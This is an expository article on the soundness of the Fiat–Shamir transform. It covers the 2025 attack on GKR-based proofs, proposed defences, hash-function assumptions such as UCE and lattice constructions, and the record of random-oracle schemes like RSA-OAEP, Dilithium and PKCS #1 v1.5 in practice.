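A proof of computation convinces people that a program produced a certain result without their having to rerun it. Some blockchains depend on such proofs, and almost all practical proofs of this kind use the Fiat–Shamir transform. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard protocol of this kind in *How to Prove False Statements*. With any real hash function in place of the random oracle, a dishonest prover can prove false results. Earlier counterexamples, such as Goldwasser and Kalai's identification scheme, had been designed to fail, but people had studied this protocol for years and put it to use.

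### Testing an output at one point

The protocol builds on GKR, an interactive proof by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It represents the computation as a circuit C, made of layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field, such as the numbers modulo a large prime. The circuit takes a public input x and a second input w, the witness, which only the prover needs to know. The prover claims to know a w for which C(x, w) = y.

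The verifier holds a short digest of the circuit, written ⟨C⟩. The interactive version has four steps:

1. The prover sends x, y and α = comm(w), a commitment, which is a short string that ties the prover to one witness.
2. The verifier picks a random field element r.
3. The prover shows, one layer at a time, that the circuit's real output agrees with y at the point r.
4. This leaves a claim about x and w, which the verifier checks with the help of the commitment.

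Suppose a circuit has two output values, y₀ and y₁. They define the line ŷ(X) = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)·X, which equals y₀ at X = 0 and y₁ at X = 1. Two outputs agree at a point if their lines meet there. Different outputs give different lines, which meet in at most one point. If the field has 2^128 elements, a false output passes the test at a random r with probability at most 2^-128. For longer outputs, the protocol uses a polynomial in several variables instead of a line.

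After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes r = h(⟨C⟩, x, y, α) with a hash function h, and computes the later challenges the same way. The hash input includes everything the prover has chosen so far, so a prover who changes any of it gets a new r.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

In the basic attack, the prover uses a circuit C* that has no public input, and claims that its output is y* = (0, 0). Given a witness w, the circuit does the following:

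1. It computes α = comm(w).
2. It computes γ = h(w, y*, α), using w in the place where the verifier uses the circuit's digest.
3. It outputs (γ, γ − 1).

The two output values always differ by 1, so no witness produces (0, 0) and the claim is false. The prover chooses w = ⟨C*⟩, the digest of the circuit, so the γ that the circuit computes equals the verifier's challenge r. The line through the real output is γ − X, and the line through the claimed output is zero everywhere. The two lines agree at X = γ, which is the point the verifier tests. The prover now has a true claim to prove and follows the honest procedure for the rest of the proof. The attack always succeeds and requires no search.

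As a toy example, work modulo 101 with comm(w) = 3w + 5 and h(ψ, y*, α) = ψ² + α, and suppose the digest of C* is 17. If the witness is also 17, the commitment is 56 and γ is 289 + 56 = 345, which is 42 modulo 101. The circuit outputs (42, 41). The verifier's challenge is also 42, so 42 − X is zero at the challenge. If the witness is 18 instead, the circuit outputs (80, 79), but the verifier's challenge is 45, and 80 − X is not zero at 45.

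The attacker supplies the circuit's digest as a witness. The circuit needs the digest to compute the challenge, but writing it into the circuit would change the circuit and therefore the digest. Because the digest depends on the circuit's gates and not on its inputs, the attacker can finish the circuit first and supply the digest afterward. The challenge also depends on the commitment to the witness, which the circuit can compute because it has the witness. Khovratovich and colleagues credit the idea to Canetti and colleagues, whose attacker submits a hash function's own description as the message.

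The attack fails in the interactive protocol, where the circuit has to produce γ before the verifier draws r, so γ matches r with probability 2^-128. It also fails with a random oracle, because no circuit can contain one. The random oracle proof is correct, but it covers only circuits that cannot compute the verifier's challenges.

### Two theorems and a backdoor

The first theorem concerns adaptive soundness. The attacker learns h and comm, then chooses a circuit, an input, an output and a proof. It wins if the verifier accepts although no witness gives that output. The protocol is adaptively sound if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. Khovratovich and colleagues prove that the protocol fails this definition for every hash function and every commitment scheme of the required type, provided it accepts circuits of sufficient depth, or number of layers. The depth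 required is only what it takes to compute one commitment and one hash, plus a small constant.

A careful verifier might refuse a circuit that only outputs (γ, γ − 1). The second theorem shows how to hide the attack in a useful circuit. For any circuit C, input x* and output y*, the attacker can build a new circuit that gives the same output as C on every input, and can still produce an accepted proof that the new circuit outputs y* on x*.

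The altered circuit first computes the real output y = C(x, w). It then forms the list (γ, γ − 1, y, y*) and passes it to a small selector, which computes (a − b)·(c − d) + d from the four entries a, b, c and d. The selector returns c if a = b + 1, and d if a = b. The first entry is always 1 more than the second, so the circuit returns y whatever γ is.

The prover still claims y*. In the part of the proof that covers the selector, it acts as if the list were (0, 0, y, y*), for which the selector does return y*. This part ends with a claim about the list at a new point r′. At a point z with first coordinate z₁, the real and false lists differ by (γ − z₁) times another factor. If γ equals the first coordinate of r′, the lists agree at r′, and the prover can finish honestly with the real one.

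The circuit therefore has to predict that coordinate, which it does by running the selector part of the proof internally as both prover and verifier. It generates the challenges using h and its own digest from the witness. This is not circular, because the false list does not contain γ.

Any guarantee for this protocol would therefore have to depend on how the circuit is written, not only on the function it computes. The altered circuit never gives a wrong output, so running it on test inputs cannot reveal the backdoor, and someone would have to inspect its gates to find it.

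### Hash functions inside circuits

The attack needs a circuit that computes the hash function, and many applications already include one. Polyhedra Network's *Introducing Expander* advertises that its GKR-based system can prove about 4,500 computations per second on a laptop for Keccak, the permutation inside SHA-3 and Ethereum's hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues warned Polyhedra about the attack.

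A recursive proof compresses many proofs into one by showing that the prover ran the verifier on them and that the verifier accepted. The circuit must therefore contain the verifier, including its hash function h. The blog Cryptography Engineering points out that the random oracle model cannot describe such a circuit, so no random oracle proof applies to recursion. Designers have meanwhile made hash functions more efficient to compute in circuits. In their 2026 draft specification of the transform, Orrù and Cathie Yun count that efficiency as an advantage for recursion. The draft claims soundness in the random oracle model and does not list the 2025 attack in its references.

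Refusing every circuit that visibly contains h would not stop the attack. A universal circuit reads a program from the witness and runs it, and that program can compute the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues use a standard result of computability theory by which a program can work with its own code. The program computes the commitment to itself, then the challenge, and returns γ. The universal circuit does not depend on h, except that it must run long enough for the program to finish. The attack therefore also breaks non-adaptive soundness, in which the circuit is fixed before the attacker starts. However, the circuit is too deep to be practical.

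A version of the attack that needs less computation targets a circuit that reads another circuit, w_C, and its input, w_in, from the witness. With many commitment schemes, comm(w) is the sum of comm(w_C) and comm(w_in). The prover can then commit to the inner circuit first and include that commitment in w_in, where it serves as the digest. Khovratovich and colleagues could not apply this version directly to commitments based on FRI, a method that uses only hash functions, but it works against the many FRI-based systems that commit to different parts of their data separately.

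### What still stands

The attack exposes no weakness in any particular hash function, and SHA-256 is as hard to invert as before. It also does not affect the interactive protocol, or proofs about a fixed circuit too simple to compute h. Schnorr signatures and the identification schemes for which Fiat and Shamir devised the transform each prove one specific kind of statement, so the attacker has no circuit to choose. The transform is also provably sound for a version of GKR. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues built a special hash function for it and assumed that learning with errors is very hard, but their result covers ordinary computations, not committed witnesses.

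Whether the attack is practical depends on who supplies the circuit. The protocol is standard, but the attack uses circuits that nobody would write by accident. An outsider therefore can't use it against a system that proves a single published computation, but may be able to use it against one that accepts programs from its users. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Schneier on Security, calls the result exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks.

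### Making the challenge harder to compute

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping the circuits too weak to compute the hash. A designer can use a deeper hash function, perhaps by applying it repeatedly, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. They know of no attack on a protocol with these restrictions, but they leave open whether such a protocol is secure.

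Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, object that this is usually impractical. The verifier has to compute the hash too, so a hash that is harder than the circuit makes checking the proof more expensive than running the computation. Their own transform, XFS, adds a proof of work, which is a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve but little to check:

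1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle z.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the circuit has gates.
3. It hashes the statement, the first message and the solution s to get the challenge.

The verifier receives s with the proof and only has to check s. The circuit from the attack would need s to compute the challenge, but the circuit is too small to solve the puzzle. The prover cannot supply s as part of the witness either, because z depends on the commitment to the witness and the prover learns z only after committing.

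Bitcoin's puzzle is unsuitable because a guess solves it with probability 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the expected number of attempts. Arnon and Yogev instead have the prover build a tree of hashes over ℓ/2 entries that contain z, where each value is the hash of the two below it. A further hash selects λ entries at random, and the prover reveals the hashes that connect them to the top. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, ℓ can be 2^22. The prover then computes about four million hashes, while the verifier computes about 2,700 to check 128 entries, or about 21 per entry. An attacker who computes 2^60 hashes before seeing the puzzle and at most 2^20 afterwards solves it with probability about 2^-68.

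To test the idea, Arnon and Yogev use a model in which circuits may query the random oracle. The ordinary transform fails in this model, as it does in reality, and they prove that XFS is secure there for a class of three-message protocols. The theorem does not cover GKR, which has more rounds. GKR's verifier also relies on a short description of the circuit, which a circuit containing a random oracle doesn't have. Arnon and Yogev take the theorem as evidence that an attack on GKR with XFS would need a new technique. XFS does not stop some of the older, contrived attacks, including the one on the more general version of Barak's protocol.

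*Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025) lists three defences in Google's Longfellow, which also uses GKR. The system proves only a specific computation, its hash is deeper and has more gates than the circuit, and it includes a proof of work in the style of XFS. Because the verifier's running time is not the bottleneck in Longfellow, a long run of zeros at the end of the hash input is enough for the proof of work, and Arnon and Yogev's objection to an expensive hash does not apply. Cascudo and colleagues consider these defences adequate, though Yogev, who designed XFS, is a co-author.

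### Statements that a program generates

In GKR, unlike many other proof systems, the prover does not commit to every intermediate value of the computation. Khovratovich and colleagues think this made their attack possible, but they warned that other protocols might fail too. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to a different class of protocols. Many recent systems automatically convert a user's program into the statement to be proved, usually in a format called R1CS, which is a list of equations that each multiply two sums of variables and compare the result with a third sum.

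The weakness arises when the prover derives the first challenge from the program rather than from the equations the program generates. An attacker who controls the program can then break soundness if the conversion from program to equations is expressive enough. According to Fenzi, this affects any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable conversation before the statement is fixed. These protocols include variants of Spartan and Aurora, two proof systems for R1CS.

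The repair is to derive the first challenge from the generated equations. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as the same protocol applied to equations not generated by a program. The repair does not settle whether that protocol is sound with a real hash function.

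## Replacing the random oracle with stated assumptions about hash functions

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 work because a hash function is a public program and a random oracle is not. A proof that assumes only properties a real function can have would avoid this gap. Ran Canetti, who co-wrote the 1998 counterexamples, began looking for such proofs in 1997. Most random oracle proofs use only some of the oracle's properties, so a theorist can name the ones a proof needs and look for a real function that has them.

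Canetti started with the random oracle's secrecy. Its digest of x reveals nothing about x, except that it lets someone check a guess. Preimage resistance is much weaker, since a function can be hard to invert and still reveal half of its input. Canetti's function adds randomness to every digest. To hash x, it picks a random group element r and outputs r together with r^x. In the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, the digest of 7 might be (4, 8) one time and (9, 4) the next. Someone who guesses 7 can confirm that 4^7 is 8, but Canetti proved from a strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption that the digests otherwise look like random pairs.

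Few schemes could use this function or its early successors. In *Instantiating Random Oracles via UCEs* (2013), Bellare, Hoang and Keelveedhi attributed this to the insistence on properties that theorists could derive from standard assumptions. They looked instead for one property strong enough to serve many schemes, and were willing to assume that a good hash function has it.

### Universal computational extractors

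Their property, called UCE for universal computational extractor, concerns a hash function H(k, x) with a key k that eventually becomes public. If the attacker never learned k, an ordinary keyed function that looks random would do. If the attacker knew k from the start, it could compute every output itself, and no function could look random to it. The definition therefore splits the attacker into two programs:

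1. A game picks a random bit b and a random key k.
2. The first program, the source, sends inputs to an oracle without knowing k. If b = 1 the oracle answers with H(k, x), and if b = 0 it answers with a random function.
3. The source writes a message L, the leakage, and stops.
4. The second program, the distinguisher, receives k and L but cannot query the oracle. It outputs a guess b′.

The advantage of the pair is 2·Pr[b′ = b] − 1, which is 0 if the distinguisher guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. Without a restriction on the source, no function would be secure, because the source could leak an input x with the answer y and the distinguisher could check whether H(k, x) = y. Bellare and colleagues therefore allow only unpredictable sources. A source is unpredictable if, when a random function answers its queries, any efficient program given L has only a negligible probability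 of finding an input the source queried. H is UCE-secure if every pair of an efficient unpredictable source and an efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage.

A block cipher with k as its key fails this test. The source can query a 128-bit x whose first 64 bits are random and last 64 are zeros, and leak only the answer. The distinguisher then decrypts the answer with k and checks for the zeros. Bellare and colleagues instead suggest HMAC, a standard way of feeding a key into a hash function such as SHA-256.

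Bellare, Hoang and Keelveedhi proved that UCE-secure functions exist in the random oracle model, so the model still supports the assumption. They argue that assuming UCE security is an improvement because cryptanalysts can try to refute a precise statement about HMAC, whereas "behaves like a random oracle" has no exact meaning. They compare their approach to pairing-based cryptography, where theorists check new hardness assumptions in the generic group model and then prove schemes secure from the assumptions alone.

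### A proof without the oracle

Encrypt-with-Hash, which derives the coins for an encryption by hashing the public key and the message, was one of eleven applications of UCE. In the UCE version, the public key also contains the hash key k.

An attacker on the scheme has two parts with no shared memory. The first prepares two lists of hard-to-guess messages. The second receives the public key and the encryptions of one list, and must guess which list was encrypted. The proof turns this attacker into a source and a distinguisher. The source generates the encryption keys, runs the attacker's first part, picks one list at random and queries the oracle for the coins. It uses them to encrypt the chosen list, then leaks the ciphertexts, the encryption key and a note of which list it picked. The distinguisher adds k to complete the public key, runs the attacker's second part, and outputs 1 if its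 answer matches the note.

The attacker faces the real scheme if the coins came from H, and ordinary encryption with fresh coins if they came from a random function. In the second case it can do little better than guess. So an attacker that names the right list three times in four against the real scheme would give the distinguisher an advantage of about 1/4, which contradicts the assumption about H. The source is unpredictable because the messages are hard to guess and the encryption hides them.

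The source has to choose its inputs before k is revealed. This stops it from hashing the function's own seed, so the general impossibility of correlation intractability does not apply. The same restriction means the method cannot prove Full Domain Hash secure, because the attacker there knows every input. Bellare and colleagues also tried letting the distinguisher send messages back to the source, but found an attack on every version they wrote down.

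### Breaking the assumption

Within a year, Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach (2014), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation and UCEs*, showed that no function is UCE-secure in this sense if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Their source picks a random x and obtains the answer y. It then writes a program that takes a key k and outputs 1 if H(k, x) = y and 0 otherwise. It leaks an obfuscated copy to the distinguisher, which runs the copy on the key it has received. The program always outputs 1 if y came from H, and almost never does if y is random.

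The attack counts only if the source is unpredictable, which requires x to stay hidden when y is random. Suppose keys have 128 bits and outputs have 256. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible values of y match some key, so with probability at least 1 − 2^-128 the program outputs 0 on every key. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish its obfuscated copy from that of a program that always outputs 0 and does not contain x. As a toy example, take x² + k·x + 1 modulo 101 with eight keys, 0 to 7. At x = 10, its only outputs are the multiples of 10 from 0 to 70. If y is 40, the program outputs 1 on key 4, and if y is 57, it outputs 0 on all eight keys. When a real hash function's outputs are shorter than its keys, the source can test several inputs in one program.

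In 2014 it was uncertain whether such obfuscators existed. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai have since constructed one from much better-studied assumptions, so the attack's premise is likely true. So a random oracle satisfies the original UCE definition, but probably no real function does. The layered approach had moved the false premise from the scheme into the assumption, where cryptanalysts could find it.

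The repair holds the source to a stronger condition, statistical unpredictability, under which even a program with unlimited computing power cannot find the source's inputs if it makes only a limited number of oracle queries. The obfuscated program hides x only from efficient programs, so the attacking source no longer qualifies. An obfuscator that hid x even from programs with unlimited computing power would imply results in complexity theory that most researchers consider very unlikely.

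Some applications survive this change. One is the encryption scheme for key-dependent messages, which is insecure when the hash is a Davies–Meyer function. In the UCE version, the sender encrypts m under a secret key K by picking a fresh hash key k and sending k and H(k, K) ⊕ m. The source picks K, computes the message from it, queries the oracle on K and leaks the masked message. If the oracle's answer is random, the leakage is random whatever the message is, so a program with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess a 128-bit K, even if m is K itself. With several ciphertexts, the proof needs a version of the assumption with several hash keys, and it covers only messages fixed before the hash keys are public.

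The repaired version does not suit public-key schemes well. The 1993 encryption scheme sends f(r), which a program with unlimited computing power can invert to find r. Encrypt-with-Hash has the same difficulty. Bellare and colleagues later proposed a narrower assumption for it, but if obfuscators for Turing machines exist, Brzuska and colleagues' attack on Encrypt-with-Hash rules out that assumption too.

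### Fiat–Shamir from lattice assumptions

Fiat–Shamir needs a different property, correlation intractability, because the attacker knows the hash key and every input. No function has this property for all evasive relations, but soundness needs it only for the relation between a cheating prover's first message and the challenges that prover could answer. In 2019, Canetti, Yilei Chen and five co-authors showed how to build a hash function that has it when each first message has at most one such challenge and an efficient program can compute that challenge.

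Manuel Blum's protocol for proving that a network has a closed route visiting every point once has this form. The prover shuffles the points and commits to the shuffle and the shuffled network. The verifier then flips a coin. On heads the prover opens everything, and on tails it opens only the links on the route. If the network has no such route, a cheating prover can prepare for heads or tails, but not both. If the commitments are encryptions, anyone with the decryption key can check whether the prover committed to an honest shuffle. If it did, it might be able to answer heads but not tails, and otherwise it might be able to answer tails but not heads. With 128 repetitions, each first message a therefore has at most one bad challenge f(a), which a program containing the decryption key can compute quickly.

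It must be infeasible to find an a for which H(a) = f(a). The construction uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The hash key is an encrypted program, which in real use is a dummy, and the digest of a is the encrypted result of running that program on a under encryption.

In the proof, the theorist replaces the dummy with a program that computes f(a), decrypts it as if it were a ciphertext, and outputs the opposite bit. Suppose even numbers are encryptions of 0 and odd numbers are encryptions of 1. If f(a) is 58, it decrypts to 0, so the program outputs 1. The digest is an encryption of that 1, so it is odd and cannot be 58. The digest therefore differs from f(a) for every a, and no attacker can find a match. If an attacker could find one with the dummy, that success would reveal which program the key contains, which the encryption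 is supposed to hide.

The replacement program contains a decryption key and is encrypted under the matching public key, so the proof needs the extra assumption that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts its own key. Later in 2019, Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian removed this assumption with a related construction that relies only on the hardness of learning with errors. A fast method for that problem would also solve problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and nobody knows a fast method for those. Every claim with an efficiently checkable witness can be translated into one about routes through a network, so the result gives single-message zero-knowledge proofs for all such claims, using a public string set up beforehand.

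The lattice results cover only proofs with a computable bad challenge, so they avoid the known barrier to proving Fiat–Shamir sound for every proof that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. They don't cover Schnorr signatures, where every h is a power of g. There is therefore no false claim to rule out, and security concerns whether the signer knows x.

### What avoiding the oracle costs

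The lattice hash function computes on encrypted data, which takes far more work than computing SHA-256, and its key must be large enough to hold the bad-challenge program. Zhandry notes that some functions of this kind are entirely impractical, and that their assumptions can be so strong that it is unclear whether the result is "more secure". Designers have more often removed the oracle by changing the scheme. By June 2013, Bellare and colleagues had counted 286 papers with "without random oracles" in the title. Most of these papers were about schemes that were less efficient than the originals and quite different from them.

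Koblitz and Menezes argue that removing the oracle can also introduce weaknesses. One of their examples is a signature scheme that Rosario Gennaro, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin published in 1999. The public key is an RSA modulus N and a number s, and a signature on m is a number σ for which σ^H(m) = s modulo N. The scheme's security proof uses no random oracle, but it assumes a strong form of the RSA assumption and that H is division intractable, meaning that nobody can find a message whose hash divides the product of the hashes of other messages.

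With N = 33 and s = 2, the signature on a message with hash 27 is 8. Anyone can cube it to get 17, a valid signature on a message with hash 9. At realistic sizes, a forger looks for a message whose hash has only small prime factors. For each factor p, the forger tries about p other messages to find one whose hash is a multiple of p, then requests a signature on it. Jean-Sébastien Coron and David Naccache showed in 2000 that this takes much less work than the designers had conjectured. The digest needs about 1,024 bits to match the strength of 1,024-bit RSA, rather than the 512 the designers had suggested. The attack would work just as well on a random oracle with short outputs, so the problem is the new assumption, which nobody had studied enough to choose its parameters.

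The second example is pairing-based encryption. In the scheme by Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin, the recipient computes a pairing value from a secret point and hashes it to obtain the mask on the message. The security proof treats the hash as a random oracle. Some later schemes drop the hash and multiply the message by the pairing value directly. In those schemes, an attacker who can disturb the recipient's device during the calculation and see its output can divide out the known parts, recover the faulty pairing value, and work back to the secret point. With the hash, the attacker sees only a digest of the faulty value. These fault attacks require access to the device and work only with certain pairings, but a proof without random oracles does not cover them.

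### Keeping the oracle and giving it code

Zhandry's augmented random oracle model adds a second oracle, M, to the random oracle O to represent tools that run code. M can be any oracle that meets two conditions. Each call to M must count as at least as much work for the caller as the queries M makes to O, and an efficient program must be able to imitate M for anyone who sees only M's answers. These conditions exclude, for example, an oracle that reads the entire table of O to find collisions.

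Ordinary random oracle proofs do not carry over because the reduction can no longer choose O's answers freely. If it gave the attacker a false answer, the attacker could use M to run a program that queries the true O, and compare. Zhandry's proof for Encrypt-with-Hash with lossy encryption avoids this problem by first switching to a public key whose ciphertexts contain almost no information about the messages, which requires no change to O. The messages are then hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, so neither the attacker nor M queries O on them except with negligible probability. The encryption coins therefore look freshly random, and the proof can replace the messages with random ones.

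The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform can be insecure even when the underlying encryption is lossy. Zhandry constructs an M that encrypts a secret random message with the transform and gives the private key to anyone who returns the message. The underlying encryption remains secure, since nobody can find the message. But the transform is supposed to resist attackers who can request decryptions, and such an attacker can have the message decrypted and return it to get the key. Zhandry proposes a replacement that encrypts under many public keys at once, so that the reduction can answer decryption requests itself.

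For Fiat–Shamir, soundness requires a public random string longer than the prover's two messages combined. Proving zero knowledge normally depends on programming the oracle. Zhandry avoids this by hashing the first message with a separate random string for each bit of the challenge. A simulator can then make up a conversation first and draw random strings until each bit matches the challenge, which takes two tries per bit on average. Signatures remain an open problem because the reduction has to answer signing requests efficiently, which seems to require programming.

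### No hash function is best at everything

Zhandry proved that a well-designed hash function need not have every property that some other hash function has. The proof uses a program much like the one that broke UCE.

Anti-lossiness clashes with one-wayness with auxiliary input. Anti-lossiness makes the hash H(k, x) of a random x hard to predict under every key k. One-wayness with auxiliary input requires that x stay hard to recover from its hash, even given any side information that does not itself give x away. Functions with either property exist under assumptions about discrete logarithms and related problems.

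Now let the side information be an obfuscated program that contains a random x. Given a key k and a value y, the program outputs x if H(k, x) = y, and 0 otherwise. Zhandry assumes an obfuscator strong enough that the program reveals no more than a limited number of queries to it would. If H is anti-lossy, someone with just the program can find x only by guessing a hash of it. When each guess succeeds with probability at most 2^-100, even 2^40 guesses find x with probability at most 2^-60, so the program is legitimate side information. But someone who also has k and y = H(k, x) can run the program on them to get x. An anti-lossy function is therefore never one-way with auxiliary input.

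A function that is not anti-lossy can escape. For example, if H(k, x) is k·x modulo 101, key 0 sends every input to 0, so anyone can get x by running the program on key 0 and value 0. The program then no longer counts as side information.

SHA-256 with the key placed in front of the input is probably anti-lossy, since a prefix that made the output predictable would be a serious flaw. Zhandry concludes that it probably lacks the second property. His argument depends on an obfuscator that nobody has built from standard assumptions, but ruling one out also looks difficult. The argument doesn't settle whether SHA-256 has any other particular property, such as the one Fiat–Shamir needs for Blum's proof.

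## How schemes with random oracle proofs have fared in use

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has the properties that schemes with random oracle proofs require of it. But engineers have used such schemes for about thirty years, and attackers have had good reason to look for weaknesses in them. The table lists widely used schemes and the main problem with each.

Schemes with random oracle proofs include RSA-OAEP for encryption and RSA-PSS for signatures. Another is EdDSA, a Schnorr signature on an elliptic curve in which the signer derives the nonce r by hashing a secret together with the message. ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for signing, became US standards in 2024 and should also resist quantum computers. PKCS #1 v1.5 encryption, an older RSA scheme, never had a random oracle proof.

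| Scheme | Proof | Trouble | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKCS #1 v1.5 encryption | None | Attackers can decrypt messages by sending altered ones to a server (1998) | The scheme itself |
| RSA-OAEP | Random oracle, from the RSA assumption | The first proof was wrong (2001) | Error in the proof |
| RSA-OAEP | As above | Attackers can decrypt messages if the server reveals why decryption failed (2001) | Leak outside the model |
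| RSA-PSS | Random oracle, from the RSA assumption, with little loss | No known break | |
| Schnorr, EdDSA | Random oracle, from discrete logarithms | A signer who uses the same r for two messages reveals the key | Departure from the scheme |
| ECDSA | Only with an ideal group or a similar idealization | One proof implied that signatures are not malleable, which is false | Ideal group |
| ECDSA with a shared key | As above, for the signature | One participant could recover the whole key (2023) | Departure from the scheme |
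| ML-KEM | Random oracle, from a lattice problem | Some implementations of its forerunner, Kyber, took a time that depended on the secret key | Leak outside the model |
| ML-DSA | Random oracle, from lattice problems | The proof for its forerunner, Dilithium, had a gap (2023) | Error in the proof |

### Encryption without a proof

Before encrypting with PKCS #1 v1.5, the sender puts the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, and a zero byte in front of the message, in that order. A server typically returns an error if a decrypted ciphertext doesn't have this format. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed in 1998 that an attacker can use these errors to decrypt a message.

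The attack works because anyone can multiply a number hidden by RSA. If c hides m, then c·s^e hides m·s. In the small example with N = 33 and e = 3, the ciphertext 5 hides 14, and 5 × 2^3, which is 7 modulo 33, hides 28. The attacker sends c·s^e for many values of s. Whenever the server accepts one, m·s modulo N must start with the bytes 0 and 2. This restricts it to a narrow range, which rules out most values of m. For a 1,024-bit key, about 2^20 ciphertexts are enough to find m.

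SSL 3.0, which then protected web traffic, was vulnerable because the server sent an alert when the format was wrong. According to Kudelski Security's *Breaking RSA OAEP with Manger's attack* (2018), the ROBOT attack showed that the problem persisted nineteen years later.

In the standard security game for encryption, the attacker receives a target ciphertext and may request the decryption of any other. This shows the attacker which ciphertexts the recipient rejects, the only information Bleichenbacher's attack needs. Any attempt to prove the scheme secure in that game would therefore have failed, with or without a random oracle.

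### Errors in proofs

The 1998 revision of PKCS #1 adopted OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994, as a defence against Bleichenbacher's attack. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random r and uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute s = (m‖0…0) ⊕ G(r) and t = r ⊕ H(s). The ciphertext is f(s‖t), where f is RSA. The recipient reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext unless the zeros reappear.

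The reduction in the original proof has to answer decryption requests without the private key. It searches the attacker's oracle queries for an r and an s that produce the submitted ciphertext, and rejects if it finds none. This is safe for most values of r, because an attacker who has not queried G on r has almost no chance of getting the zeros right. Shoup pointed out an exception in *OAEP Reconsidered*, which is the value r* on which the sender of the target ciphertext queried G. An attacker who reuses r* without querying G on it can make a valid ciphertext that the reduction wrongly rejects.

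Suppose the attacker knows the target's two parts, s* and t*. It picks a non-zero string Δ and sets s = s* ⊕ (Δ‖0…0) and t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s). The recipient computes t ⊕ H(s) = t* ⊕ H(s*) = r* and decrypts the message as m ⊕ Δ. The attacker then recovers m by XORing the result with Δ.

OAEP's proof was supposed to work with every trapdoor permutation, not only RSA, which hides both parts of the padded message, s and t. Another permutation could be hard to invert and still reveal s, while letting anyone change the hidden t to t ⊕ δ for a chosen δ. OAEP would be insecure with such a permutation. Shoup proved that no black-box reduction can establish OAEP's security from the difficulty of inverting the permutation alone.

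*RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, by Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, repaired the proof by making the stronger assumption that nobody can recover even s from f(s‖t). For RSA, recovering s is as hard as recovering both s and t, so the original assumption is enough. Shoup had already found a proof for the exponent 3, and wrote that RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

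The repaired proof guarantees little at practical key sizes because its reduction may have to try every pair of queries to G and H. If an attacker makes 2^60 queries to each, the reduction may need 2^120 evaluations of RSA, whereas common estimates put the work of factoring a 1,024-bit modulus near 2^80. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such an attacker at that size. Shoup proposed a variant, OAEP+, with a more efficient reduction and a proof that works for any trapdoor permutation, but the standard kept OAEP.

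The second error affected Dilithium, which NIST had already selected for standardization. Dilithium is similar to Schnorr's scheme but uses lattices. The signer's reply is a random mask plus the challenge times the secret, and some replies would reveal information about the secret. The signer discards those and starts again, a method called Fiat–Shamir with aborts.

Like the proof for Full Domain Hash, Dilithium's proof needs a reduction that can produce signatures without the signing key, and that step had a gap. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*, found it in 2023 while rewriting a version of the proof in a form that a computer can check. The researchers who wrote that version confirmed the problem, and there seemed to be no simple patch. The paper's conference slides report the same gap in every earlier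 proof of the method.

The new proofs established the same level of security without changing Dilithium's parameters, and Barbosa and colleagues checked the one for non-quantum attackers by computer. Another team independently found and fixed the flaw. Because the method is common, Barbosa and colleagues urged others who had used it to check their papers.

Neither error led to an attack. But of the seven schemes in the table with proofs, two had a faulty proof when a standards body chose them, and the error in OAEP's went unnoticed for about six years. Both were mathematical mistakes in proofs that already assumed a perfect random oracle, so a better hash function would not have helped.

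### Leaks outside the model

*A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (Manger, 2001) describes an attack on RSA-OAEP that works even though the scheme has a valid proof. In the standard, the padded message s‖t is one byte shorter than the modulus N. After decrypting, the recipient checks that the result fits in that length, and only then removes the masks and checks the message's integrity. The attack works if the attacker can tell which of these checks failed.

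As a toy example, let N = 33 and B = 8, and suppose the hidden number m is 5. The attacker multiplies it separately by 2, 5, 6 and 7, which gives 10, 25, 30 and 2 modulo 33. The server finds the first three too large, but not the fourth.

1. Because 2m is too large, m is at least 4.
2. Because 5m is too large, m is not 7, since 5 × 7 is 2 modulo 33.
3. Because 6m is too large, m is not 6, since 6 × 6 is 3 modulo 33.
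4. Only 4 and 5 remain, and 7 × 4 = 28 would be too large, so m is 5.

At realistic key sizes, each answer roughly halves the range. The attack takes about 1,100 queries for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key, compared with about a million for Bleichenbacher's attack.

The standard already told programmers to return the same error message in both cases. Manger listed ways their programs might reveal the difference anyway, such as a misspelled word, a detailed log or a difference in timing. The ciphertext can come with a parameter string of any length, which many programs would hash only after the first check. He wrote that an attacker could make the string 10 megabytes long, so that the delay from hashing it could be timed with a wristwatch.

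In the proof's security game, decryption returns either a message or a single rejection. A server that reveals which check failed gives the attacker more information than the game allows, and the attack would work just as well if G and H were true random oracles. A standard-model proof in the same game would not rule it out either. Koblitz and Menezes, in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, discuss such side channels, along with the padding problems of SSL and TLS, as examples of inadequate definitions.

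### Hashing too little

The Fiat–Shamir transform is secure in the random oracle model if the prover computes each challenge by hashing the claim and all its earlier messages. Programmers have often left some of these inputs out of the hash.

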